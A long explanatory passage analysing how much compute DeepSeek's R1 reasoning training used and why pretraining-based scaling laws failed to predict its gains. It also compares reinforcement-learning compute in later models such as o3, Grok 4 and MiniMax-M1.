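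The two explanations may differ less than they seem to. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long solution is roughly the product of the chances of getting each step right. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes a 50-step solution about once in 70,000 attempts, so even 1,024 attempts would almost always fail. If practice on easier problems raises its accuracy to 95 percent per step, it completes the solution 8 percent of the time. The training has only made existing skills more reliable, yet the model can solve a problem that was practically out of reach before. R1's answers run to thousands of tokens, so small gains in reliability could have had a large effect.

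*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improved a model's behaviour by changing the probabilities of its outputs, while its internal representations of arithmetic errors stayed much the same. At least for arithmetic, this supports the view that reinforcement learning sharpens abilities the base model already has.

These studies suggest that short runs on small models mostly make them more reliable at problems they could already sometimes solve, and that training on suitably hard problems can also produce new abilities. R1-Zero's run was long and covered several subjects, so it may well have done some of both. But even the evidence for new abilities comes from models that could already solve many related problems.

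### Why some base models improve more

The same training produces very different results on different base models. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) attributes much of this to four habits:

- checking one's work (verification)
- giving up on a failing approach and trying another (backtracking)
- splitting a problem into parts (subgoal setting)
- working back from the desired result (backward chaining)

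Models that already had habits of checking and reconsidering their work improved more under reinforcement learning. When the researchers taught these habits to other models with a small amount of fine-tuning, those models also improved substantially, which suggests that the habits are a cause of the improvement. Yue and colleagues cite several studies that found such habits in base models before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's growing use of words like "wait" may therefore be a habit from V3-Base becoming more common.

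The text a base model learned from evidently matters as well as its size. DeepSeek considers size more important because its early attempts with small models failed, but another of its experiments shows that a small model can work. DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a model that Alibaba had specialized in mathematics, for about 10,000 steps. The trained model scored 22.3 percent on AIME 2024 and 18.1 percent on AIME 2025, while Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version scored 7.9 and 4.6 percent.

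### Gains from random rewards

Even rewards that contain no information can raise a model's accuracy. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with randomly assigned rewards. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Other models, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, often gained nothing from uninformative rewards.

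Random rewards should cancel out, since a good answer is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to GRPO's clipping, which usually limits a token's new probability to between 0.8 and 1.2 times the old one. For a token that starts at 0.9, the upper limit is 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08. A probability can't exceed 1, so clipping never stops the increases, but it does stop the decreases at 0.72. Random rewards therefore make common choices slightly more common. One common choice in Qwen2.5-Math-7B was to reason by writing code without running it, and the share of answers that did so rose from 65 to over 90 percent. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* notes that accuracy rose along with the use of code.

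Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, which is that the model had already seen the test problems. They gave models the first 60 percent of each problem's text and asked them to continue it.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500: rest of the problem reproduced exactly | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| MATH-500: correct answer from the partial problem | 53.6% | 2.4% |
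| AIME 2024: rest reproduced exactly | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025: rest reproduced exactly | 0% | 0% |

Random rewards could then have helped the model recall solutions it had memorized. To rule out memorization, Wu and colleagues used a program to generate new arithmetic problems and trained the Qwen model on them. Correct rewards steadily improved its accuracy, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewards for wrong answers quickly reduced it. This is good evidence that real learning needs correct rewards. The experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations, though, because long arithmetic expressions differ from MATH-500 problems in other ways besides being new.

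Part of the apparent gain may come from low starting scores. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat template made the Qwen base models much less accurate, so some of the improvement came from adapting to the format. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also warns that changes to the prompt, such as omitting the instruction to box the answer, can shift these models' starting scores considerably. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat what its base model achieves with a few examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

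Researchers still disagree about what causes the random-reward gains. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the evidence, notes that the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, which is consistent with contamination. But it also cites work that found gains in models outside the Qwen family and judged the effect of clipping too small to explain them. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo 2 with random rewards, using random tokens in place of the questions. The results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem preceded the tokens, so the prompt alone can bring out useful behaviour for random updates to reinforce.

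These findings are a reason for caution about results that rest only on Qwen models and old benchmarks, including some on both sides of the pass@k debate. They are less of a problem for R1, because DeepSeek started from a different base model and R1's lead over V3 was larger on the 2025 AIME problems than on the 2024 ones. Learning the format could still account for some of R1-Zero's rise on AIME 2024, because V3-Base had not been trained to answer questions.

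### Teaching small models with R1's answers

In distillation, a model learns from the answers of an existing strong reasoning model and needs no reinforcement learning of its own. DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models on R1's examples. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9 percent on AIME 2024, three times GPT-4o's score. The versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 55.5, 69.7 and 72.6 percent.

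DeepSeek also compared distillation with direct reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B:

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Fine-tuning on R1's examples | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

Distillation was better on every test, and much cheaper. Two to three passes over 4.3 billion tokens take

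6 × 32 billion × 4.3 billion × (2 to 3) ≈ 1.7 to 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP,

between a sixth and a quarter of the 1.0 × 10^22 FLOP estimated earlier for the reinforcement-learning run. DeepSeek's recipe may not have been the best one for this model, but others have not come close to the distilled version's score either. The developers of DAPO reported just over 50 percent on AIME 2024 with the same base model, and Wen and colleagues reached about 44 percent when they repeated that training.

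Yue and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k they tested, which was not true of the models trained with reinforcement learning. A stronger teacher can provide solutions that a model would almost never find by itself, whereas reinforcement learning can use such solutions only after the model finds them.

A much smaller set of examples can be enough to start a model reasoning. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on only 1,000 questions with written-out reasoning, chosen for difficulty, diversity and quality. They also controlled how long the model reasoned, using a technique they call budget forcing. If the model began to end its reasoning early, their software added "Wait" and the model continued. The fine-tuned model beat o1-preview on competition mathematics by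 up to 27 percent, and budget forcing raised its AIME 2024 score from 50 to 57 percent.

The lower of those scores is slightly above the 47 percent that DeepSeek got from more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the related base model. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes that the reasoning ability was latent in the pretrained weights. A thousand examples can hardly teach much mathematics, so this strongly supports the elicitation view. However, s1 began from an instruction-tuned model, and AIME 2024 is an old benchmark for the Qwen family.

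The reasoning in those 1,000 examples came from Google's Gemini, which had itself needed expensive training. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that a later version, s1.1, used reasoning written by R1 instead. Training a model to copy good reasoning takes little compute, but another developer has already used compute on the search that produced it.

### The dispute over OpenAI's outputs

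Soon after R1's release, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If so, some of R1's ability might have come from distillation, and part of the compute behind that ability would be OpenAI's.

DeepSeek says in the supplement that it added no synthetic data to V3-Base's pretraining text. But some web pages in that text contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not intentionally include text generated by OpenAI's models in the final phase of pretraining, when developers often use their best data.

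V3-Base is unlikely to have learned o1's style of reasoning from the web, because its training text ends about two months before o1 appeared. After o1's release, OpenAI showed users only summaries of its reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected the full chains of thought for post-training. Older OpenAI models did not write such long reasoning, but their worked solutions could still have made V3-Base better at mathematics.

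DeepSeek offers the Qwen2-Math-7B experiment as further evidence. Alibaba released that model in August 2024, before o1, and reinforcement learning still improved its reasoning. This shows that the method doesn't depend on examples from o1. It doesn't show what data DeepSeek used for R1, and outsiders would need access to the training data to find out. The model's AIME score of 22 percent is also far below R1's 80 percent.

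Whether V3-Base learned from OpenAI's outputs doesn't affect the estimate of 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP for R1's additional training, which depends on the number and length of the rollouts and examples. But if those outputs contributed a lot, the estimate would understate the compute that a developer without access to them would need to get the same result.

The models distilled from R1 show how large the omission can be. Training the 32-billion-parameter version took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP on top of its own pretraining. Generating the 4.3 billion tokens of examples took another 3 × 10^20 FLOP, or several times that including rejected attempts. The smaller model's total leaves out the more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train the model that generated most of those examples, which is over a thousand times the compute used for the distillation.

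## Why estimates from pretraining compute miss the gain

Analysts usually forecast a model's test scores from its training compute in two steps. They use the compute to predict the model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token, and then use the loss to predict its scores. Some skip the loss and fit scores directly to compute. Both methods predict almost equal scores for V3 and R1.

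### From compute to loss

The best-known formula for loss comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this equation to the results:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with a perfect predictor, because no model can always predict which of several reasonable words a writer chose. The reducible loss is the sum of two penalties, the N term for limited model size and the D term for limited training. People call the equation the Chinchilla scaling law, after the model the team built to test it.

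The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart and found that the original fit did not match them. The fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had rounded one exponent too coarsely. With V3's 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, the two sets of constants give:

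| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| α and β | 0.339 and 0.285 | 0.348 and 0.366 |
| Irreducible loss (E) | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Penalty for size | 0.106 | 0.102 |
| Penalty for data | 0.073 | 0.032 |
| Predicted loss of V3 | 1.872 | 1.951 |
| Change with 5% more tokens | −0.0010 | −0.0006 |
| Change as a share of reducible loss | −0.6% | −0.4% |

R1 has the same number of parameters as V3, so its additional compute can enter the formula only as more tokens. An increase of 5 percent is generous, since that is R1's share of GPU-hours and its share of FLOP is nearer 1 percent. Even with 5 percent more tokens, the predicted loss hardly changes.

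The absolute losses in the table are rough. The formula describes dense models, and V3's pretraining took nearly 70 times as much compute as training a 16-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens would. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla equation to small runs, tested it on runs up to 50 times larger, and found that its predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew. But such an error would have to be enormous to turn a change of 0.001 into a large one.

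A developer who can choose both the size of the model and the amount of data gets a little more from extra compute. The best plan shrinks both penalties at the same rate, and the reducible loss then falls in proportion to

C^(−γ), where γ = αβ / (α + β).

This exponent is about 0.15 with the original constants and 0.18 with the corrected ones. Increasing compute by 5 percent lowers the reducible loss by 0.7 to 0.9 percent, and a tenfold increase lowers it by about a third.

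### From loss to scores

A model with a high loss fails nearly every hard problem and a model with a very low loss solves nearly all of them. Most of the change happens in between, so analysts usually fit an S-shaped curve. With R for the reducible loss, one such curve is

accuracy = 1 / (1 + (R / R₅₀)^s).

R₅₀ is the reducible loss at which a model solves half the problems, and s sets the steepness of the curve. For a multiple-choice test, the curve would also need a lower limit to account for guessing.

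Nobody has fitted this curve well for DeepSeek's models, because too few of them have both known compute and comparable scores. The example below therefore assumes s = 7, which means ten times the compute takes a model from about 20 to about 80 percent. It places V3 at its AIME 2024 score of 39.2 percent and uses the exponent of 0.18, as if DeepSeek had divided the extra compute optimally.

| Compute added to V3's pretraining | Fall in reducible loss | Predicted AIME score |
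|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| 5% | 0.9% | 40.7% |
| 20% | 3.2% | 44.7% |
| 100% | 12% | 60% |
| 330% | 23% | 80% |

R1 scored 79.8 percent, a gain of 41 points. The forecast for 5 percent more compute was a gain of 1.5 points. Epoch AI's early estimate put R1's reinforcement learning at about 20 percent of V3's pretraining compute. That estimate was far too high, but even it would have led to a forecast of only 5.5 points.

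A steeper curve would not fix the forecast. For 5 percent more compute to explain R1's score, s would have to be about 30 times as large. A model trained with 10 percent less compute than V3 would then score about 1 percent on AIME, and developers would see large differences in score between models trained with nearly the same compute.

Measured pretraining loss also fails to account for the capability gain between two OpenAI models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability scale. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

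### Why a larger total does not repair the estimate

The table above already includes reinforcement-learning compute in the total, but the forecast still fails because it treats R1's extra training as slightly more pretraining.

Unlike pretraining, reinforcement learning with GRPO makes a model more likely to produce answers that end correctly, whatever their wording, and its objective does not reward predicting web pages. R1 could therefore solve far more problems than V3-Base even if it were no better, or slightly worse, at predicting ordinary text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Developers measure this loss on the base model, which V3 and R1 share, so a forecast based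 on it would predict the same performance for both.

A FLOP also has different effects in the two kinds of training. V3-Base learned from 14.8 trillion next-token predictions, while R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million scored rollouts. Such a small number of scores could hardly teach a model many new facts, but it greatly improved R1-Zero's reasoning.

If R1's gain in mathematics was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, Epoch AI's central estimate for other early reasoning models, then matching it would have taken another 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining. DeepSeek used about 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP for R1's additional training, so each FLOP of it produced as much gain as about 850 FLOP of pretraining. On a test where reasoning does not help, the same training produced almost no gain, so no single factor can convert one kind of compute into the other.

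Part of R1's advantage also comes from inference compute, which training totals leave out. The curves used to predict scores from loss or compute mostly describe models that give short answers. Reasoning training moves a model onto a different curve, which can't be predicted from the old one.

Trends over time cannot easily separate these causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models appeared, but developers expanded reinforcement learning, increased inference compute and had their models write out reasoning within the same few months. The exception was WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. If so, the size of the gain depends on how closely a test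 resembles the training, which a compute total does not measure.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers can also work backwards, from the improvement to the pretraining compute that would have produced it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call the result the compute-equivalent gain. They calculate it in four steps:

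1. Measure the score of a model trained as efficiently as possible with compute C.
2. Measure the score of the same kind of model, also trained with compute C, after adding the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need for that higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

One of their examples concerns a verifier, a model that picks the best of many candidate solutions to a mathematics problem. Training the verifier on human marks for each step, rather than on final answers alone, raised accuracy by about 8 points. A model with roughly 200 times as much pretraining compute was 20 points better than the smaller one. If accuracy rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the gain is 200^(8/20), or about 8. (This relationship is much flatter than the curve assumed for AIME above, where ten times the compute added 60 points.)

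Often there was too little data to fit any line, so Davidson and colleagues settled for a lower limit. When a small model with the technique beats a larger model without it, the gain is at least the ratio of their training compute. These are some of the results:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time compute, share of pretraining | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
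| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Training on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |

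Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning for them typically took less than 1 percent of the pretraining compute. In that sense R1 continued a pattern, since post-training that used little compute had produced large gains on particular tasks for years.

InstructGPT's gain of 3,900 does not make it as capable as a model with 3,900 times the pretraining compute, because more pretraining improves performance on most tasks, while many of these techniques improve it on only a few. The estimated gain also depends heavily on the fitted line. For Minerva, a model fine-tuned on scientific text, a straight-line fit with majority voting gave a gain of 1,200,000 on the MATH benchmark and 6 on a set of easier word problems. Davidson and colleagues take the implausibly high values as a sign that a straight line does not describe how scores grow.

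### Epoch AI's estimate for reasoning models

In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied this method to o1 and its successors. It fitted an S-curve to the pretraining compute and scores of OpenAI's GPT models, then used the curve to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, the estimate was about 9 times as much as GPT-4o had used. Across GPQA, the hardest level of MATH and a mock version of AIME, the central estimate was about 10 times, with a plausible range from 1 to 100. Epoch AI thought the reasoning models had probably used less than 20 percent more training compute than the models they came from.

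Anthropic's models gave similar results. Epoch AI compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning. The gain differed by task, and with the largest reasoning budget it was four times as large on the mock AIME as on GPQA. But Claude gained more on MATH than on the mock AIME, whereas OpenAI's models gained more on the mock AIME.

Comparing Claude 3.5 and 3.7 also gives a rough split between the gains from training and inference. Claude 3.7 was better than 3.5 even without extended reasoning, and turning on extended reasoning improved it by about as much again. The two gains multiply, so a tenfold gain split evenly would be about 3.2-fold from each. But even without extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5, so some of the gain attributed to training also came from longer answers.

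Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection. Models improved little at writing fiction or at guessing where a photograph was taken. Scores on most other benchmarks rose by more than 5 percentage points. Reasoning had a wider effect than many earlier techniques, but benchmarks tend to consist of closed questions with checkable answers, which are the tasks where reasoning training works best.

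Several of the inputs are guesses. OpenAI has not said which base model o3 came from, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may differ from 3.5 in more than its reasoning training. The curve also does not separate the effect of compute from improvements in pretraining methods between successive GPT models, so it overstates the effect of compute and understates the gain from reasoning. At the upper end, the hypothetical model could not exist because there is not enough text to pretrain it.

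Epoch AI did not produce a figure for R1. Besides the shortage of data, V3 had learned from an earlier R1-series model, and R1's training included supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning. The curve assumed earlier for AIME shows how much such choices matter:

| Comparison | Gain with s = 7 | Gain with s = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| V3 to R1 (39.2% to 79.8%) | 4.3 | 18 |
| V3-Base to R1-Zero (15.6% to 77.9%) | 11 | about 110 |

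The first comparison probably underestimates the gain, because V3 already had some of R1's ability, and the second may overestimate it, because V3-Base had never been trained to answer questions. A gain of around 10 would be unsurprising for R1 in mathematics, but the evidence does not support a more exact estimate.

### The link from compute to loss moves too

Forecasts from compute would be unreliable even for base models if the relationship between compute and loss kept changing. Chinchilla is an example of such a change. Hoffmann and colleagues trained it with about the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but gave it a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens. With the corrected constants, the formula predicts a reducible loss 14 percent lower than Gopher's. Achieving the same reduction through compute alone would have required more than doubling it.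 Chinchilla did beat Gopher on most tests.

The formula can account for Gopher and Chinchilla because it includes both model size and amount of data, but it cannot account for better methods or better text. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data made training 12 times as efficient and newer model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient, judged by scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. These results may not carry over to large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most innovations it tested gave small gains at any scale, while the largest gains depended on how much compute the developer used. The constants in a scaling law therefore go out of date at a rate that depends on scale.

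In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released an unusually direct record of such changes (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). It covers the loss, also called log-perplexity, of 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of the company's own code. In an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*) fitted two straight lines to these figures, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

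The break could have occurred without compute becoming more effective, because the trend tracks progress over time and OpenAI did not grow its compute at a steady rate. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and a backlog of computing power at once. That would explain the break without any sudden acceleration in research. To predict the break, a forecaster would still have needed to know about the company's delays and unpublished methods as well as its chips.

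In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports concern that the shape of the graph could be a measurement artifact, but thinks this is unlikely. The set of test code is small, and OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can affect the loss per token if the company did not correct for it.

The record before the break supports the lesson of R1. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. Since the break, loss has fallen quickly without an equally sharp rise in capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report,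 describes a METR note on why the loss departed from its trend while broad capability scores did not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

### What compute and loss can still predict

Compute does better at predicting the strength of the base model. Kaplan regards loss as an excellent research tool for that purpose. An estimate from pretraining compute can serve as a rough floor, since later training usually adds ability. R1 is consistent with this, as it scored far above the forecast of about 40 percent on AIME. The floor is not guaranteed, because a developer can use compute poorly, as Gopher's did, or make a model worse at some tasks during post-training.

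Ranking finished models by compute is less reliable. A September 2025 analysis, listed in Epoch AI's work on *AI software progress*, concluded that GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 was still among the best models of its time. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had each used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that people often overestimate how much compute they used. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported the remark in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

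Observational scaling laws can describe R1's gain only after someone has tested R1 or a close relative. This limits a more serious defence of forecasting, which is that analysts used the wrong curve and could predict reasoning models well by fitting a new one. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed observational scaling laws in 2024. They compared about 100 public models instead of training a new series, summarized each model's benchmark results as a few underlying capabilities, and let each family of models have its own efficiency at turning compute into those capabilities. The method can describe R1 as using compute more efficiently than V3, but an analyst has to learn that efficiency from benchmark results.

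The *Epoch Capabilities Index* also combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so it can compare models even when one test is too easy or too hard to distinguish them. Small differences in score still mean little. Epoch AI puts GPT-5 Pro at 150.3, with a range from 148.9 to 152.5, which includes GPT-5's score of 150.0. GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, scored 155.1, above that range.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026), Ivanov used this index to test how much of a reasoning model's ability its base model explains. Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models (models anyone can download) with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured each base model's loss on text and code newer than any of the models' training data. A simple formula using only that loss and the finished model's release date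 accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the index. It made little difference whether the loss was measured on code, web pages or other text.

This is good evidence that loss remains informative among models that have all had reasoning training. However, release date accounts for much of the improvement. At a fixed loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year (95 percent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved. The date is a proxy for everything that loss doesn't capture, including better reinforcement learning and longer answers. With 19 models and a steady upward trend, a good fit to past releases also doesn't guarantee a good forecast of the effect of the next change in method.

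V3 and R1 show the limit of the formula. They have the same base model and came out 25 days apart, so Ivanov's trend would put R1 about half a point above V3. However, the formula doesn't apply to V3, which is not a reasoning model. It can track gradual improvement after developers have adopted reasoning training, but an outsider must first know that they have adopted it.

Companies made that change at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* separates the index by company and finds that progress roughly doubled in speed at OpenAI in 2024 but at Anthropic only in late 2025. Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning may explain both changes, although others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help with its research. Between those dates, a curve fitted to the whole industry would have been too low for OpenAI and too high for Anthropic.

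Frequent refitting can correct for such shifts, but the corrections are large. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with a different capability index and tracked the least training compute with which any model had reached each level of ability. That amount fell about 60-fold a year, or by half every two months. The exact rate depends on subjective weights for the levels, and it describes developers catching up with results that others have already achieved. At anything like that rate, a compute-to-capability curve that was accurate in January would by summer overstate the compute needed for the same ability several times over.

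## Reinforcement-learning compute in later reasoning models

Developers have put far more compute into reinforcement learning since R1, but they have published few absolute figures. R1's extra training took about 1 percent as many operations as its base model's pretraining. In July 2025, xAI described its reinforcement learning as equal in scale to pretraining. By December, DeepSeek had raised its budget to more than 10 percent of pretraining cost. These comparisons are in different units and cover different work, so the rise from 1 to 10 percent may be much smaller than it looks.

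### Low spending at the start of 2025

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted the increase about a week after R1's release. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he argued that every company was still spending so little on reinforcement learning that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. Several companies could therefore make a good reasoning model cheaply if they already had a strong pretrained model. Amodei called this a temporary "crossover point" and expected it to end as companies raised their spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions.

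The $294,000 that DeepSeek later disclosed falls between Amodei's two amounts, so his claim about low spending was right at least for R1. However, he gave no figure for any particular company. He also argued in the essay for strict controls on chip exports to China, and that case is stronger if cheap reasoning models are temporary.

In its May 2025 review, Epoch AI found usable figures for two other models. Nvidia reported 140,000 H100-hours for the reinforcement learning of Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which it had developed from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. At 30 percent utilization that is about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.4 percent of Llama's pretraining. For Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, Epoch AI multiplied the number of steps, problems per step and rollouts per problem by a rough average length:

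90 × 64 × 8 × 10,000 ≈ 460 million tokens.

At 6 FLOP per parameter, this comes to about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 0.01 percent of pretraining compute. Using 8 FLOP per parameter, as for R1, would raise the estimate by a third.

Nvidia's and Microsoft's models both scored well on benchmarks, but both were first trained on reasoning examples from stronger models. Nvidia used R1's, and Microsoft used those of OpenAI's o3-mini. An outsider therefore cannot tell from a model's scores how much reinforcement learning it had.

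### From o1 to o3

OpenAI released o3, the successor to o1, in April 2025. OpenAI (2025) reported raising both training compute and inference-time reasoning by another order of magnitude, and the passage makes clear that the training compute was for reinforcement learning. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches o3 and o4-mini AI models that think with images*, researchers at the press conference spoke of more than ten times the training compute of previous versions. OpenAI did not give the amount of compute, either in absolute terms or as a share of pretraining compute.

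The company also showed a chart of AIME scores against compute, with the final o3 at ten times the compute of o1. The presenters did not explain the horizontal axis, but Epoch AI concluded that it almost certainly shows reinforcement-learning compute alone. The first o1 point has about one ten-thousandth of o3's compute but already scores around 25 percent, and a model with so little total training compute could hardly reach that score.

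Converting the tenfold increase from o1 to o3 into FLOP requires an estimate of o1's reinforcement-learning compute. If o1 used about as much as R1, roughly 3 × 10^22 FLOP, then o3 used about 3 × 10^23. Using Epoch AI's older estimate for R1 gives 6 × 10^24 for o3. Neither number is reliable, because o1 is probably a larger model than R1 and OpenAI may have trained it more or less efficiently than DeepSeek trained R1.

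SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o. If that is right, o1 and o3 had the same pretraining compute, so the tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute between them was also a tenfold increase as a share of pretraining.

### Grok 4 and pretraining scale

xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the announcement of the company's July 2025 model, describes reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. According to xAI, the run used over ten times as much compute as earlier ones, and new software and algorithms had made training six times as compute-efficient. TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier posting record benchmark scores* (2025), a news summary, reports equal spending on pretraining and reinforcement learning.

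The announcement gives no figures for FLOPs, GPU-hours or training time, and does not specify the baseline for the tenfold increase. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reported it as ten times the reinforcement-learning compute of Grok 3. At the launch, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba claimed ten times more than any rival model, according to R&D World. Ba could hardly have known this, since OpenAI had not published its figures.

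Musk said at the same event that total training compute had grown tenfold from Grok 3 to Grok 4. That is hard to reconcile with an equal split of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning, because Grok 4's pretraining alone would then have used five times as much compute as all of Grok 3's training. Musk was more likely describing the growth in reinforcement learning.

The sixfold gain in efficiency is also ambiguous. If xAI got six times as many FLOP from each GPU-hour, the run used ten times the FLOP of an earlier one but only 1.7 times the GPU-hours. If the model learned six times as much from each FLOP, the run was equivalent to using sixty times the earlier run's compute at the old efficiency.

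A rough calculation shows what scale is possible. Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* assumes that reinforcement learning achieves 5 to 20 percent of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15 to 35 percent for pretraining. If the chips have the H100's peak speed, 30 days on the whole cluster would give

200,000 × 2.6 million seconds × 989 trillion × (0.05 to 0.20) ≈ 2.6 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

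Even the lower figure is about 700 times the compute used in R1's additional training. But xAI did not disclose how long the run lasted or whether it used the whole cluster, so this only illustrates what the hardware could do.

### MiniMax-M1

The Chinese company MiniMax gave much more specific figures. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that the full reinforcement-learning run took three weeks on 512 H800 chips and cost $534,700 in rental fees. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed, that cost corresponds to about 267,000 GPU-hours, or just under 22 days on 512 chips, which agrees with the reported three weeks. R1's total was a little over half that number of GPU-hours.

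The $534,700 leaves out a much larger expense. Before the reinforcement learning, MiniMax continued pretraining an earlier model on 7.5 trillion tokens, 70 percent of them from science, code, books and reasoning-related text. M1 has 45.9 billion active parameters, so this took

6 × 45.9 billion × 7.5 trillion ≈ 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP,

almost two thirds of what V3's entire pretraining took. At V3's utilization it would have needed about 1.7 million GPU-hours and cost $3.3 million, six times as much as the reinforcement learning. MiniMax did this partly to prepare the model for reinforcement learning, so some of the cost arguably belongs to reasoning training.

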